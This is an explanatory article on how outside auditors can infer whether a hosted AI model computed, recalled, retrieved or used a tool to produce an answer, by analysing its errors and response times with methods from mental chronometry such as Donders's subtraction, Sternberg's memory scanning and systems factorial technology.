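# Inferring How an AI Model Produces Its Answers from Its Errors and Response Times

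## Four ways to produce an answer and what an outsider can measure

People who use a deployed AI model see its answers but seldom see how it produced them. The model may have worked out an answer, recalled it from training, read it on a web page just before answering, or used a calculator. The difference matters when judging the model. For example, a high score on a mathematics exam is good evidence of ability if the model solved the problems, but weak evidence if the answer key was in its training data.

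Psychologists have faced the human version of this problem since the nineteenth century. They cannot watch a person add or remember, so they time responses, collect mistakes and ask what kind of mental process would produce that pattern. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on a task that required only a reaction and on one that also required a choice, and took the difference as the time needed to choose. Mental chronometry, the field that followed, still relies on such measurements. Someone auditing an AI service from outside is in a similar position. Unlike Donders, the auditor can repeat a question a thousand times without tiring the subject, but the company running the service can change what reaches the auditor.

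### Four strategies for one sum

A strategy is the kind of process that produces an answer. When a model is asked to add two 30-digit numbers, there is a single right answer, but at least four strategies could produce it.

The model can make a tool call, which is a request to outside software. It writes a line of code, an interpreter runs it, and the model copies the result into its reply. The model can also use document retrieval. If a teacher once posted this exact sum with its solution, a web search could find the page and the model could read the digits off it. If the same page was in the training data, the model may be able to answer by recall, without a search, because training may have stored the digits in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. (Psychologists call recall "retrieval", but in AI that word usually refers to documents.) Finally, the model can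 do the arithmetic itself, by internal computation.

Internal computation can happen in a single pass through the model's layers, or the model can first write out intermediate steps in units of text called reasoning tokens, which users often never see. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass has a fixed depth, so it struggles with any procedure whose number of steps grows with the problem, while a model that writes its steps down can keep going until it has finished. Addition is less of a problem for a single pass because a circuit of fixed depth can work out all the carries in parallel, so a model might well get a 30-digit sum right this way.

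A correct answer consists of the same digits whichever strategy the model uses. Nwadike and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy is too weak a measure of reasoning, since memorised answers and shortcuts score just as well. They propose examining the written steps, but an outside auditor often does not get them.

The model usually picks the strategy for each request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a question depends on current information and answers directly when it concerns mathematics or established facts. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude may also skip the reasoning step on a simple request. Claude can also combine strategies. With newer versions of the search tool, it writes code that filters the search results before it reads them. A few hundred answers from one service are therefore likely to come from a mixture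 of strategies. The auditor cannot always switch a strategy off. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error when a request tries to disable reasoning, and OpenAI documents the same behaviour for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From request to reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A request may first wait in a queue. Then, in a stage called prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. It generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives the usual measure of speed for this later stage, the average time per output token. At ten milliseconds per token, the model generates 100 tokens per second.

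A model reads a short prompt in very little time, but the computation grows steeply for very long ones. In *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) put the computation for a 32,000-token prompt at four times that for a 16,000-token prompt. Writing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens written. An arithmetic question is short, so most of the time that could reveal a strategy is spent writing tokens and waiting for tools.

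Services usually offer streaming, sending tokens as the model generates them. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. Without streaming, this delay equals the total time because the whole reply arrives at once (Gaikwad, 2026, *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a work-in-progress draft). With hidden reasoning, the first visible piece may come only after hundreds of tokens that the user never receives. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, therefore defines a separate measure for the time to the first token of the actual answer.

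### The signals and who controls them

The developer that runs the model and the network that carries the messages can both affect what an auditor measures. So can a relay, a third-party service that resells access to another company's model, if there is one.

| Signal | What it reflects | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and their errors | The strategy, plus any filter on the output | Developer, relay |
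| Time to first token | Network, queue, prompt reading, and any hidden reasoning or tool use before the first visible text | Developer, relay, network |
| Gaps between tokens | Writing speed, and pauses for reasoning or tools | Developer, relay, network |
| Total time | Everything from sending the request to the last token | Developer, relay, network |
| Reported token counts | The provider's own meter | Developer, relay |

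Timing signals are easy to disturb without any intent to deceive. OpenAI advises customers who want faster visible text to have the model write a short preamble before its deeper reasoning. The time to first token is then short, and the reasoning appears as a later gap. Gaikwad describes how several tokens can travel in one network packet, producing a near-zero gap followed by a longer one. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a lightweight process drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Agrawal and colleagues note that the output then comes in bursts. Anthropic documents that the stream pauses when Claude runs a web search in the middle of a streamed reply. An auditor who sees a pause of that length cannot assume a search, because server scheduling also causes pauses.

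Token counts are less reliable than they look. OpenAI says a model may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. It reports the number with each response but withholds the text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a response with a count of 2,624. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning but returns at most a summary, which a different model writes. Users therefore can't check the number by counting the tokens themselves. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could overstate it. The paper argues from incentives and opportunity and doesn't prove that any provider has done so, but a reported count still comes from a company with an interest in the figure. Since November 2026, even Artificial Analysis has taken its token counts from the providers where they report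 them.

The company's terms forbid providers from recognising its test traffic and serving it differently, and the company checks for this by repeating measurements from independent accounts. Any auditor who relies on timing has reason to take the same precaution, especially when a relay could falsify the timings.

A black-box audit tests a system using only its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes this from deeper kinds of access. Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its next token. White-box access covers the weights and everything computable from them, and lets the auditor retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's development and deployment, including logs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding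 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses such distinctions to define three levels of access and matches them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It suggests that the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, might suffice for a minor update to an existing model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

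White-box access may be less useful than a server log for identifying a strategy, because the log records whether the service ran a web search and the weights don't. Weights become more useful when the choice is between recall and computation, since both happen inside the model.

### Response time as a sum

An auditor can write the total time for a reply as a sum of parts:

total time = network + queue + prompt reading + (reasoning tokens × time per token) + tool time + (output tokens × time per token)

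Engineers use similar sums. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) adds a model's time to first token to the time needed to stream its output at a given speed, and computes tool time as each tool's delay multiplied by the number of calls. The formula is a simplification, because a model has to read a tool's result before it continues, so prompt reading can occur several times in one reply, and because tools that run in parallel take less time than the sum of their delays.

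Suppose a service takes 3 seconds longer to answer the 30-digit sum than its usual overhead would explain. The model may have written 300 hidden reasoning tokens at 100 tokens per second, or it may have run a web search that took 3 seconds. Both would add the same delay, so measuring the total time more precisely would not distinguish them.

Measurements from real systems suggest that such coincidences are common, because tool times vary so much. *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool wait of 1.19 seconds on a web-browsing benchmark, while the slowest 5% of waits lasted about 70 seconds or more. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from their own daily use of coding agents, which lasted from milliseconds to hours. A fast code tool can add almost no time. *EffGen* (2026) measured a median of 28 milliseconds for a trivial Python program in a sandbox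 and about 70 microseconds for a calculator call. A model generating 100 tokens per second produces only about three tokens in 28 milliseconds, so it would take longer to write the code than to run it.

Response time also includes time spent waiting in a queue, which has nothing to do with the model's strategy. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that as more requests arrive at once, queueing overtakes token generation as the main source of delay within the model's share of the time, while prompt reading stays small. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of load as nonlinear. A slow answer may therefore just reflect heavy traffic. Time spent outside the model also varies by source. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that waiting for remote web services made up 49% of the time on web-search tasks and local tools only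 10.5%, so a long total did not imply heavy use of local tools.

It helps to vary the question and see which part of the response time changes. If the invented service's model needs ten reasoning tokens per digit, reasoning through a 15-digit sum should take 1.5 seconds beyond the overhead, a 30-digit sum 3 seconds and a 60-digit sum 6 seconds. A web search should take about 3 seconds at every length. A code call should slow down only slightly with length, because the model has to copy more digits into the program. With recall, the delay before the answer starts should not grow with length. Recall and searching for a page with the solution both fail on sums that the auditor has just made up at random, because no stored answer exists.

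This test assumes that changing the length affects only one stage, which psychologists call selective influence. A model that reasons through 30-digit sums but switches to code for 40-digit sums would violate this assumption. Two different processes can also produce the same slope, a problem called mimicry, as the long argument over Sternberg's memory experiments showed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has applied the method to commercial models, though to study their architecture. It sent prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models with reasoning turned off, asked for the single word "OK" and timed the first token. It fitted the delay with a curve, α + βx + γx², where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens and γ measures how sharply the curve bends upward. γ was 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 10.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was −0.2,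 which is nearly a straight line, and the data for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to show much. Epoch AI inferred that full attention, a design in which every token interacts with all earlier ones, accounts for less of the computation in the Claude models than in the GPT models.

No single delay could have supported that inference. Epoch AI shuffled the order of the prompt lengths so that a busy quarter of an hour would not affect only the long prompts. It began every prompt to a given model with the same stored opening, because early tests without one had given erratic times. For Sonnet at 100,000 tokens, the typical scatter fell from 0.318 to 0.136 seconds. Epoch AI also fitted the curves assuming that queues can only add time.

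### How much a signal should count

A 3-second delay fits reasoning. It also fits a web search, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two strategies A and B,

odds of A against B after the signal = odds before × P(signal if A) / P(signal if B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A signal supports a strategy only to the degree that the signal is less likely under the rival strategy. A correct answer is nearly certain with a code tool, and also with written reasoning if the model is strong, so its ratio is close to 1 and it barely helps distinguish the two. An error signature is a pattern of wrong answers that one strategy would produce and its rivals would not, and its ratio may be large even though the mistakes are rare.

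Invented numbers for the 30-digit sum show the difference between a weak signal and a strong one. Suppose 60% of delays from reasoning and 40% of delays from searching fall between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. A delay in that range has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so an auditor who began with even odds would put the probability of reasoning at 60%. Now suppose the auditor compares the median delay on a batch of 30-digit sums with the median on a batch of 60-digit sums, and finds a rise of more than 2 seconds. Suppose a rise that large appears in 90% of such comparisons when the model reasons. When it searches, slow pages happen to produce one in 5% of comparisons. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which turns even odds into 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

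The result also depends on the starting odds. If the auditor had good reason to think searching nine times as likely as reasoning, the same result gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The two ratios could be multiplied to give 27 only if the signals were independent once the strategy is fixed, but both signals use the 30-digit timings. The calculation also compares only reasoning and searching. A slow custom program whose running time grows with the number of digits would need its own ratio, and leaving it out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

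Epoch AI's results show that even excellent timing data can leave the cause of a delay uncertain. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the best-fitting curve makes the measurements about 10^17 times as probable as the best-fitting straight line does. The curve has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well, but a standard penalty for that barely changes the result. The delay therefore bends upward as prompts get longer, beyond reasonable doubt. But it might also bend if OpenAI's servers handled very long prompts less efficiently for reasons unrelated to attention, and the 10^17 ratio doesn't measure how probable that explanation is. Timing an open model with a known architecture and serving setup would have helped identify the cause, but Epoch AI did not report such a test.

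### Ground truth

The 90% and 5% in the example are made up. To get real values, an auditor needs ground truth, which is independent knowledge of the strategy used to produce each answer. The auditor can then measure how often each strategy produces the signal and use those rates to calibrate the likelihood ratio.

An outsider can fairly easily find out whether a model used a tool. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes how, when Claude uses a tool that runs on Anthropic's side, the response normally contains a record of the call and its result. The usage data also include the number of searches. An auditor can give the model the same arithmetic problems with and without a tool available, sort the answers by whether the records show a tool call, and tabulate the response times. Logs from coding agents are even more detailed. Those used by Zhu and colleagues include every tool call and a timestamp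 for every event, although the reasoning text is encrypted. A missing record is weaker evidence than a record, because the company that built an application on Claude may have removed it. Anthropic documents a setting that removes certain search records from the response when the search ran inside a program.

The provider reports how many tokens a model uses for hidden reasoning. Recall and single-pass computation look the same in any log, because in both cases the server receives a prompt and returns an answer with no intermediate steps. To tell these two apart with confidence, researchers need a model whose training data they know or, better, one they trained themselves.

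The number of calibration runs limits the likelihood ratio that an auditor can justify. If 20 comparisons with known searches produced no rise of 2 seconds, the true rate of such rises could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level, and the ratio as low as 0.90 / 0.14, or a little over 6. If 300 comparisons produced none, the upper bound on the rate would fall to 1% and the ratio would be at least 90.

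Calibration also goes out of date. Epoch AI later found that γ fell by 59% between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, successive versions from one developer. Software alone can have a larger effect. Singh and colleagues cite an image-recognition model that took 2.3 milliseconds under one software framework and 285 milliseconds under another, on the same type of device. Calibration runs therefore have to use the same service and model version as the answers being studied, and preferably alternate with them minute by minute, so that both are subject to the same queueing delays.

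## Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment and the limits of average response times

Psychologists who time mental processes have to rely on assumptions about how the parts of a response time combine, because they have no server log to check their conclusions against. Donders made the simplest assumption, that an experimenter can add a step to a task without changing the others.

### Donders's subtraction

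Donders's *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The Speed of Mental Processes", 1868) listed twelve steps between a stimulus and a response, from the first effect on the sense organ to the movement of a muscle. The whole sequence could take as little as a ninth of a second. Donders saw no way to time the mental steps directly, so he decided to insert an extra step and measure how much longer the response took.

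In one set of Donders's experiments, two people sat in front of a phonautograph, a device that traced sound waves on a rotating cylinder. One called out a vowel sound and the other repeated it as fast as possible. When Donders did the repeating, he took 201 milliseconds on average if he knew which sound was coming and 284 if he didn't. He took 237 milliseconds when any of the sounds might come but he had to repeat only one of them. He reasoned that this last version required him to recognise the sound but not to choose a response, since he could hold his mouth ready for the only one he might need. On these averages, recognition took 237 − 201 = 36 milliseconds and choosing took 284 − 237 = 47.

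The subtraction works only if the rest of the process stays the same, an assumption now known as pure insertion. Donders knew how it could fail, because he had criticised the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz for a similar assumption. Helmholtz had stimulated the skin at points nearer to and farther from the brain, and attributed the whole difference in response time to the nerve. Donders objected that the time taken in the brain might differ too. He wrote that someone who entered a room by either of two doors, did several things there and left by a third was unlikely to spend exactly the same time inside in both cases.

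Donders's own results show signs of the same problem. Recognising and naming a printed vowel took about twice as much extra time as recognising and repeating a spoken one. Yet when he had to respond to only one vowel, recognition took hardly longer for print than for sound. Donders reasoned that a person waiting for a single letter can picture it in advance. If so, removing the choice also made recognition easier, and we can't assume the 47 milliseconds were spent only on choosing.

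### Scanning a list of digits

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, found a way to make people do more of a mental process instead of adding or removing the process. In his first experiment, eight students each saw a list of one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. A warning signal came two seconds after the list ended, followed by a test digit. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been on the list and another if it had not, then tried to repeat the list in order. Each student did 144 trials after some practice. They pulled the wrong lever only 1.3% of the time, so Sternberg could assume that they nearly always had the right list in memory.

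The average response time rose along a nearly straight line, by 37.9 milliseconds per digit on the list. The line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. It gave 397 milliseconds when extended back to a list of zero digits, which Sternberg interpreted as the time for everything that doesn't depend on the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list of one, two or four digits for a whole block of trials. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, although by then they had used each list about 120 times on average.

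Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 digits per second. That is about four times as fast as anyone can silently name digits, so the scan can't be the inner speech that the students reported using to keep the list in mind.

The "yes" answers suggested that people scan the entire list even after finding the digit. Someone who stops at a match will compare an average of (s + 1)/2 digits on a list of s, but has to compare all s before answering "no". If each comparison takes 38 milliseconds, "no" times should rise by 38 milliseconds per digit and "yes" times by only 19. For lists of two to six digits, the two slopes in the first experiment differed by only 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2. In the second they differed by 1.6. Lists of one digit were an exception in the first experiment, because "yes" answers to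 them were 50 milliseconds faster than "no" answers. Sternberg suggested that scanning the whole list could be efficient if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan, since it is then quicker to check once at the end.

Sternberg also considered whether people might make all the comparisons at once. If each comparison takes a random time and the response has to wait for the slowest, longer lists still take longer, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But each extra digit adds less time than the one before. If the times follow an exponential distribution, for example, the second digit adds half as much as the first, and the third adds a third as much as the first. Sternberg calculated the steepest rise that independent comparisons of this kind could produce, and the "no" times rose more steeply than that.

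### Changing two stages at once

An experimenter can add a digit to a memorized list, but many mental processes have no obvious equivalent of an extra digit. Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) offered a more general method, called additive factors. The experimenter changes two things about a task, separately and together, and checks whether the effect of both changes on the average response time equals the sum of their separate effects.

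Suppose a task has two stages, one after the other, so that the total time is T = A + B. Blurring the test digit lengthens A by 50 milliseconds, and a more complicated hand movement lengthens B by 80. Doing both should lengthen the response by 130. If the response is 180 milliseconds longer instead, the two changes interact, and researchers usually infer that they affect the same stage.

The prediction requires selective influence, which means that each change must affect only its own stage. For example, blurring the digit must not slow the hand movement. This assumption is weaker than Donders's, because the task keeps the same stages and only their durations change. According to *Noncontextuality with marginal selectivity in reconstructing mental architectures*, Sternberg held that the sum A + B could not be tested without an assumption of this kind.

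Some experiments fit the prediction well. *Parsing a Cognitive Task* describes an experiment in which people judged numbers while the researchers varied the notation, the numerical distance and the complexity of the response. A more complex response added 249 milliseconds to the response time, and a numerical distance that made the judgment harder added 41 milliseconds. The three changes did not interact significantly in any combination, which is consistent with three successive stages, each affected by one of the changes.

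Researchers dispute how much additivity proves. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, notes that some studies reporting it may have lacked the statistical power to detect an interaction. Critics have also objected that the method assumes selective influence. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that separate stages and selective influence together predict additivity, so finding it supports both. He accepted that it doesn't prove them, because other models also predict additive averages, including some in which one process passes partial results to the next before it has finished. All the models he knew of still needed distinct processes that an experimenter could influence separately, so he thought additivity was better evidence that the processes are distinct than that they run one after another.

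Sternberg was less impressed by a claim that a single process could produce additive effects. The claim was based on a simulation of a task in which people name the colour of a printed word. The simulation varied how strong the colour was and whether the word named a different colour. If the effects were additive, a conflicting word would slow responses by the same amount at every colour strength. Sternberg pointed out that the slowdown in the simulation fell from 1.77 units at the weakest colour to 1.00 and then rose to 1.47.

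### How a parallel process can look serial

Sternberg's calculation of the steepest possible rise ruled out parallel comparisons only if the speed of each comparison does not depend on how many others are running. People may instead have a limited capacity that they divide among the comparisons. Around 1970, Townsend and several others showed that a parallel process of this kind can produce the same straight line as a serial scan.

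In the simplest version, a serial process finishes items at rate u, meaning that the current item has probability u·dt of being finished in any very short interval dt. The time per item then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/u, and the probability that the item is still unfinished after time t is e^(−ut).

Now suppose a parallel process works on all the remaining items at once and divides the same capacity equally among them. With m items left, each proceeds at rate u/m. The probability that a particular item is still unfinished after time t is e^(−ut/m). The probability that all m are unfinished is the product of m such terms:

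(e^(−ut/m))^m = e^(−ut)

The wait for the next item to finish therefore has the same distribution as in the serial process. When an item finishes, the others share its capacity, and each one's rate rises to u/(m − 1). The remaining time in an exponential process doesn't depend on how long it has already run, so the same argument applies to the remaining m − 1 items, and the next wait again has rate u. Every completion time therefore has the same distribution in both processes.

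For a list of four digits and a mean of 38 milliseconds per item, the serial process takes 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds on average. In the parallel process, each comparison starts at a quarter of full speed and would take 152 milliseconds on average if it stayed at that speed. But the remaining comparisons speed up each time one finishes. On average, the first finishes after 38 milliseconds, the next 38 milliseconds later, and the last after 152. If both processes finish the whole list before responding, they also produce the same slope for "yes" and "no". Running more trials wouldn't distinguish them, because they produce the same entire distribution of response times.

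A serial model can also mimic a parallel one. Zhang, Liu and Townsend (2018), in *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics*, describe a 1963 model of people listing, for example, all the American cities they can think of. In the model, a person draws names from memory one at a time and discards any already given, so the gaps between answers grow as fewer new names remain. This serial model is mathematically identical to one in which every name comes to mind independently and in parallel.

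A rising straight line shows limited capacity, meaning that more items take more time. A serial scan is one possible reason. Townsend argued that a flat line can be much stronger evidence, because processing more items in no more time strongly suggests parallel processing. He complained that psychologists kept treating rising lines as proof of serial scanning, often because it seemed the simpler explanation, and that this convention was becoming an accepted fact.

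### The mean interaction contrast

Telling the processes apart takes a different experiment. Systems factorial technology, which Townsend and Georgie Nozawa set out in 1995, extends the additive-factors method to parallel processes. Instead of adding items, the experimenter keeps two items and makes each one easy or hard to process. H (for high salience) marks an item that people process quickly, and L (for low salience) one that they process slowly. The four combinations are HH, HL, LH and LL, where HL means that the first item is quick and the second slow. The mean interaction contrast combines their average response times:

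MIC = LL − LH − HL + HH

It measures whether slowing one item adds more or less time to the response when the other item is already slow. Suppose each item takes 300 milliseconds when quick and 400 when slow, with no random variation and no other delays.

| How the two items are processed | HH | HL | LH | LL | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 600 | 700 | 700 | 800 | 0 |
| Together, waiting for both | 300 | 400 | 400 | 400 | −100 |
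| Together, stopping at the first to finish | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| Together, dividing one fixed capacity | 600 | 700 | 700 | 800 | 0 |

In a serial process the two delays add up, so the contrast is zero. In a parallel process that waits for both items, the two delays partly overlap, so the contrast is negative. If the parallel process responds as soon as either item finishes, the contrast is positive. It is also positive in coactive processing, where evidence from both items is added into a single total.

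The last row of the table shows the parallel process that mimics a serial one, and the contrast can't distinguish the two. When one item finishes, the other gets the full capacity, so the pair takes as long as it would in a serial process. The method fails here because slowing the first item also delays the second, which runs at half capacity for longer, and this violates selective influence. If each item ran at half speed throughout, the four times would be 600, 800, 800 and 800, and the contrast would be −200. A negative value is therefore good evidence against a serial process, while a value of zero is compatible with either a serial process or this kind of sharing.

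Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, reanalysed a memory experiment built this way. Five people each memorised two made-up words, then saw a third and said whether it was one of the two. An item was quick to reject if its consonants sounded unlike those of the test word. Only trials with the answer "no" counted, because those require checking both items. With a delay of two seconds before the test word, one participant averaged 761 milliseconds for LL, 708 for LH, 680 for HL and 591 for HH:

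MIC = 761 − 708 − 680 + 591 = −36 milliseconds

The interaction was statistically significant, so Fific classified this person as a parallel processor. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, the same person's contrast was +10, too small to distinguish from zero, and Fific classified the process as serial. Perhaps the extra 1.3 seconds led this person to change strategy, or perhaps the comparisons ran in parallel both times and the person had to divide a fixed capacity only when the delay was short. Townsend preferred that sort of explanation for why practice flattens response-time slopes, because it requires only a change in capacity, not a switch to a different kind of process.

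Averaging over people makes matters worse. If half of a group has a contrast of −30 and the other half +30, the group average is zero, which would suggest a serial process even though nobody used one. Fific had 26 sets of data from memory and visual-search experiments, some from the same people under different conditions. When he analysed each set separately with the full design, 12 looked serial, 4 parallel and 9 coactive, and one matched no model. When he averaged within each experiment, none looked serial. When he also reduced the design to the number of quick items and fitted a straight line, all 26 looked serial.

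The contrast is informative only under several assumptions. The experimenter has to know whether the response waits for both items. The hard version of each item must be slower, each change must affect only its own item, and the time spent on one item must not depend on the time spent on the other. Fific recommends a quick check that LL is the slowest condition and HH the fastest. The data set that fitted nothing failed this check, with 619 milliseconds for LL and 623 for HL. Passing the check isn't enough, though, because data can also pass when the two items share capacity.

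The method also requires many conditions, four for two items and 64 for six. Some features have no slow version. Zhang and colleagues give the example of colour, where red may be no faster or slower to process than green. Later versions of the method compare whole distributions of times, but they still require selective influence.

### What carries over to a hosted AI model

Sternberg had to infer whether people compare digits in series or in parallel, but an auditor already knows that a language model reads its prompt in parallel and writes its reply one token at a time. If an auditor ran Sternberg's task by putting a list of digits in the prompt, response times that stayed flat as the list grew wouldn't show that the model had ignored the list, and rising times wouldn't show that it had compared the digits one at a time. Parallel hardware also slows down once it has more work than it can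 do at once. The delays Epoch AI measured for Claude Sonnet 5 rose in nearly a straight line even though the model reads its prompt in parallel.

Pure insertion, the assumption that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged, is as doubtful for AI models as it was in Donders's experiments. Giving a model access to a search tool can add a description of the tool to the prompt, and may change whether the model reasons before answering. The extra time then includes the effects of these changes as well as the search itself.

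Selective influence depends on what the auditor varies. Moving the test computer to another continent should lengthen the network delay and hardly affect how many tokens the model writes. Server load is less selective. Providers usually process requests from many customers in batches, and a busy server can both keep a request in the queue longer and generate each token more slowly. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens for a short problem and 600 for a long one, at 10 milliseconds per token when the server is quiet and 15 when it is busy. The short and long problems take 3 and 6 seconds when the server is quiet, and 4.5 and 9 seconds when it is busy. The contrast is 9 − 6 − 4.5 + 3 = +1.5 seconds. It is positive because problem length and load affect the same stage and their effects multiply, not because processing is coactive.

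Batching can also reproduce the mimicry problem. Suppose two identical requests each need 3 seconds of a server's full capacity. If the server handles them in turn, they finish after 3 and 6 seconds. If it divides its capacity equally, both finish after 6. Someone who recorded only when the last reply was complete couldn't tell which had happened. Real batching is usually more efficient, since the hardware can often serve several requests with little slowdown, but the capacity left for the auditor depends on other customers whom the auditor can't see. Streaming helps because it lets the auditor see partial replies, whereas Sternberg couldn't observe a half-finished comparison. If the requests share the server, tokens from both should start to arrive early, while a queued request produces nothing until its turn comes.

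The contrast works best when the auditor controls the source of the delay. Suppose an auditor runs two websites, asks a model to compare a page from each, and makes each site respond in either 1 second or 3. If the service fetches the pages one after the other, the four combinations of delays take 2, 4, 4 and 6 seconds, and the contrast is zero. If it fetches them together and waits for both, they take 1, 3, 3 and 3 seconds, and the contrast is −2. Any constant overhead cancels out. Slowing one site doesn't directly affect how fast the other responds, so the test comes closer to selective influence than most experiments on people can. The auditor still has to shuffle the four conditions, as Epoch AI did with its prompt lengths, and check the websites' logs in case the service timed out on a slow page or used a stored copy.

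## Visual search and the shape of response-time distributions

An average response time doesn't show how much individual times vary, and that variation can be evidence about the process that produced them. Suppose someone looks for a face in a picture divided into 40 patches and checks one patch per glance. Checking the patches in order takes 20.5 glances on average and never more than 40. If the person instead picks a patch at random each time, with no memory of earlier glances, the search takes 40 glances on average, and about 13% of searches take more than 80.

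For both people, doubling the number of patches roughly doubles the average time. If the orderly searcher takes 0.2 seconds per glance and the random one 0.1, their averages are nearly the same, at 4.1 and 4.0 seconds. The two searchers would still be easy to tell apart from their full sets of times. An orderly search is equally likely to end at any glance up to the fortieth, so the distribution of times is flat. A random search is most likely to end at the first glance and a little less likely to end at each later one, which gives many short times and a long tail of slow ones.

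In *Distributional signatures of computation*, Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) propose using the shape of response-time distributions to infer how any computing system works without seeing inside it. A procedure that always takes the same number of steps produces a single spike, an ordered scan produces a flat distribution, and a gradual build-up of evidence produces a lopsided one with a long tail. They tried the idea on people searching for a picture.

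### Finding an emoticon among 320,000 pixels

The target was an emoticon of 7 × 7 black and white pixels, placed at random in a field of random black and white pixels. The images had between 400 and nearly 320,000 pixels, whereas traditional visual-search experiments often use no more than a few tens of items. The 94 participants included people recruited through the Mental Calculation World Cup. One participant did 1,398 trials, which the researchers used to illustrate the shape of the response-time distribution. The other 93 averaged 171 trials each, and the statistical comparison used only their data.

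Large images take longer to draw on a screen and require longer mouse movements. To correct for this, the researchers also timed people finding a bright pink version of the target, which stands out at once in an image of any size. They subtracted this baseline from the search times for images of the same size. Like Donders's method, this assumes that making the target pink removes the search and changes nothing else. Subtracting a baseline also can't remove trial-to-trial variation in mouse movements, although that matters little when the search is long.

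The researchers compared people with three computer models. Two were adapted from the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain response times and errors together.

### Drift diffusion and the trade-off between speed and accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first evidence of this tradeoff in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took.

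*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes how the drift diffusion model accounts for the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Noisy evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries, each of which triggers one answer. The drift rate is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards a boundary, and it is higher for easier questions. The noise makes the arrival time vary from trial to trial and sometimes carries the evidence to the wrong boundary.

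A simple version is a random walk that starts midway between the boundaries and moves one step at a time. Ratcliff and McKoon simulated three such walks, and their settings imply these averages:

| Chance that a step goes the right way | Steps between the boundaries | Errors | Average number of steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 1.7% | 48 |
| 55% | 20 | 11.8% | 76 |
| 55% | 12 | 23.1% | 32 |

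Weaker evidence (second row) makes answers slower and less accurate, while moving the boundaries closer together (third row) makes them faster and less accurate. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, a change in drift rate typically moves the 90th percentile of response times about four times as far as the 10th, while a change in the boundaries moves the 90th only about twice as far as the 10th.

An auditor who compares two AI services should likewise record errors along with times, because the faster service may use a better strategy or may just stop working on each problem sooner. But the drift diffusion model is a poor fit for most AI audits. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to single-stage, two-choice decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and they exclude reasoning tasks.

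A mixture of strategies can also produce the trade-off. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Ollman suggested that people either guess at once or work carefully, and that time pressure only changes how often they guess. If guesses take 0.2 seconds and are right half the time, and careful answers take 0.6 seconds and are always right, an even mix averages 0.4 seconds and 75% accuracy. As Heitz recounts, an early experiment with an easy colour judgment fitted this account well. Another psychologist, Swensson, then used a harder judgment and excluded the answers that were probably guesses. The accuracy of the remaining answers still varied with response time, so guessing could not fully explain the trade-off.

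### Three models with nearly straight lines

Van Valkenhoef and colleagues adapted drift diffusion to visual search by having the model track the probability that the target is at each location. At each step, the model samples one location and receives a noisy number that averages 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. It then updates the probabilities and stops when one of them passes a threshold. One version samples locations at random, while a guided version always samples the location currently most likely to contain the target.

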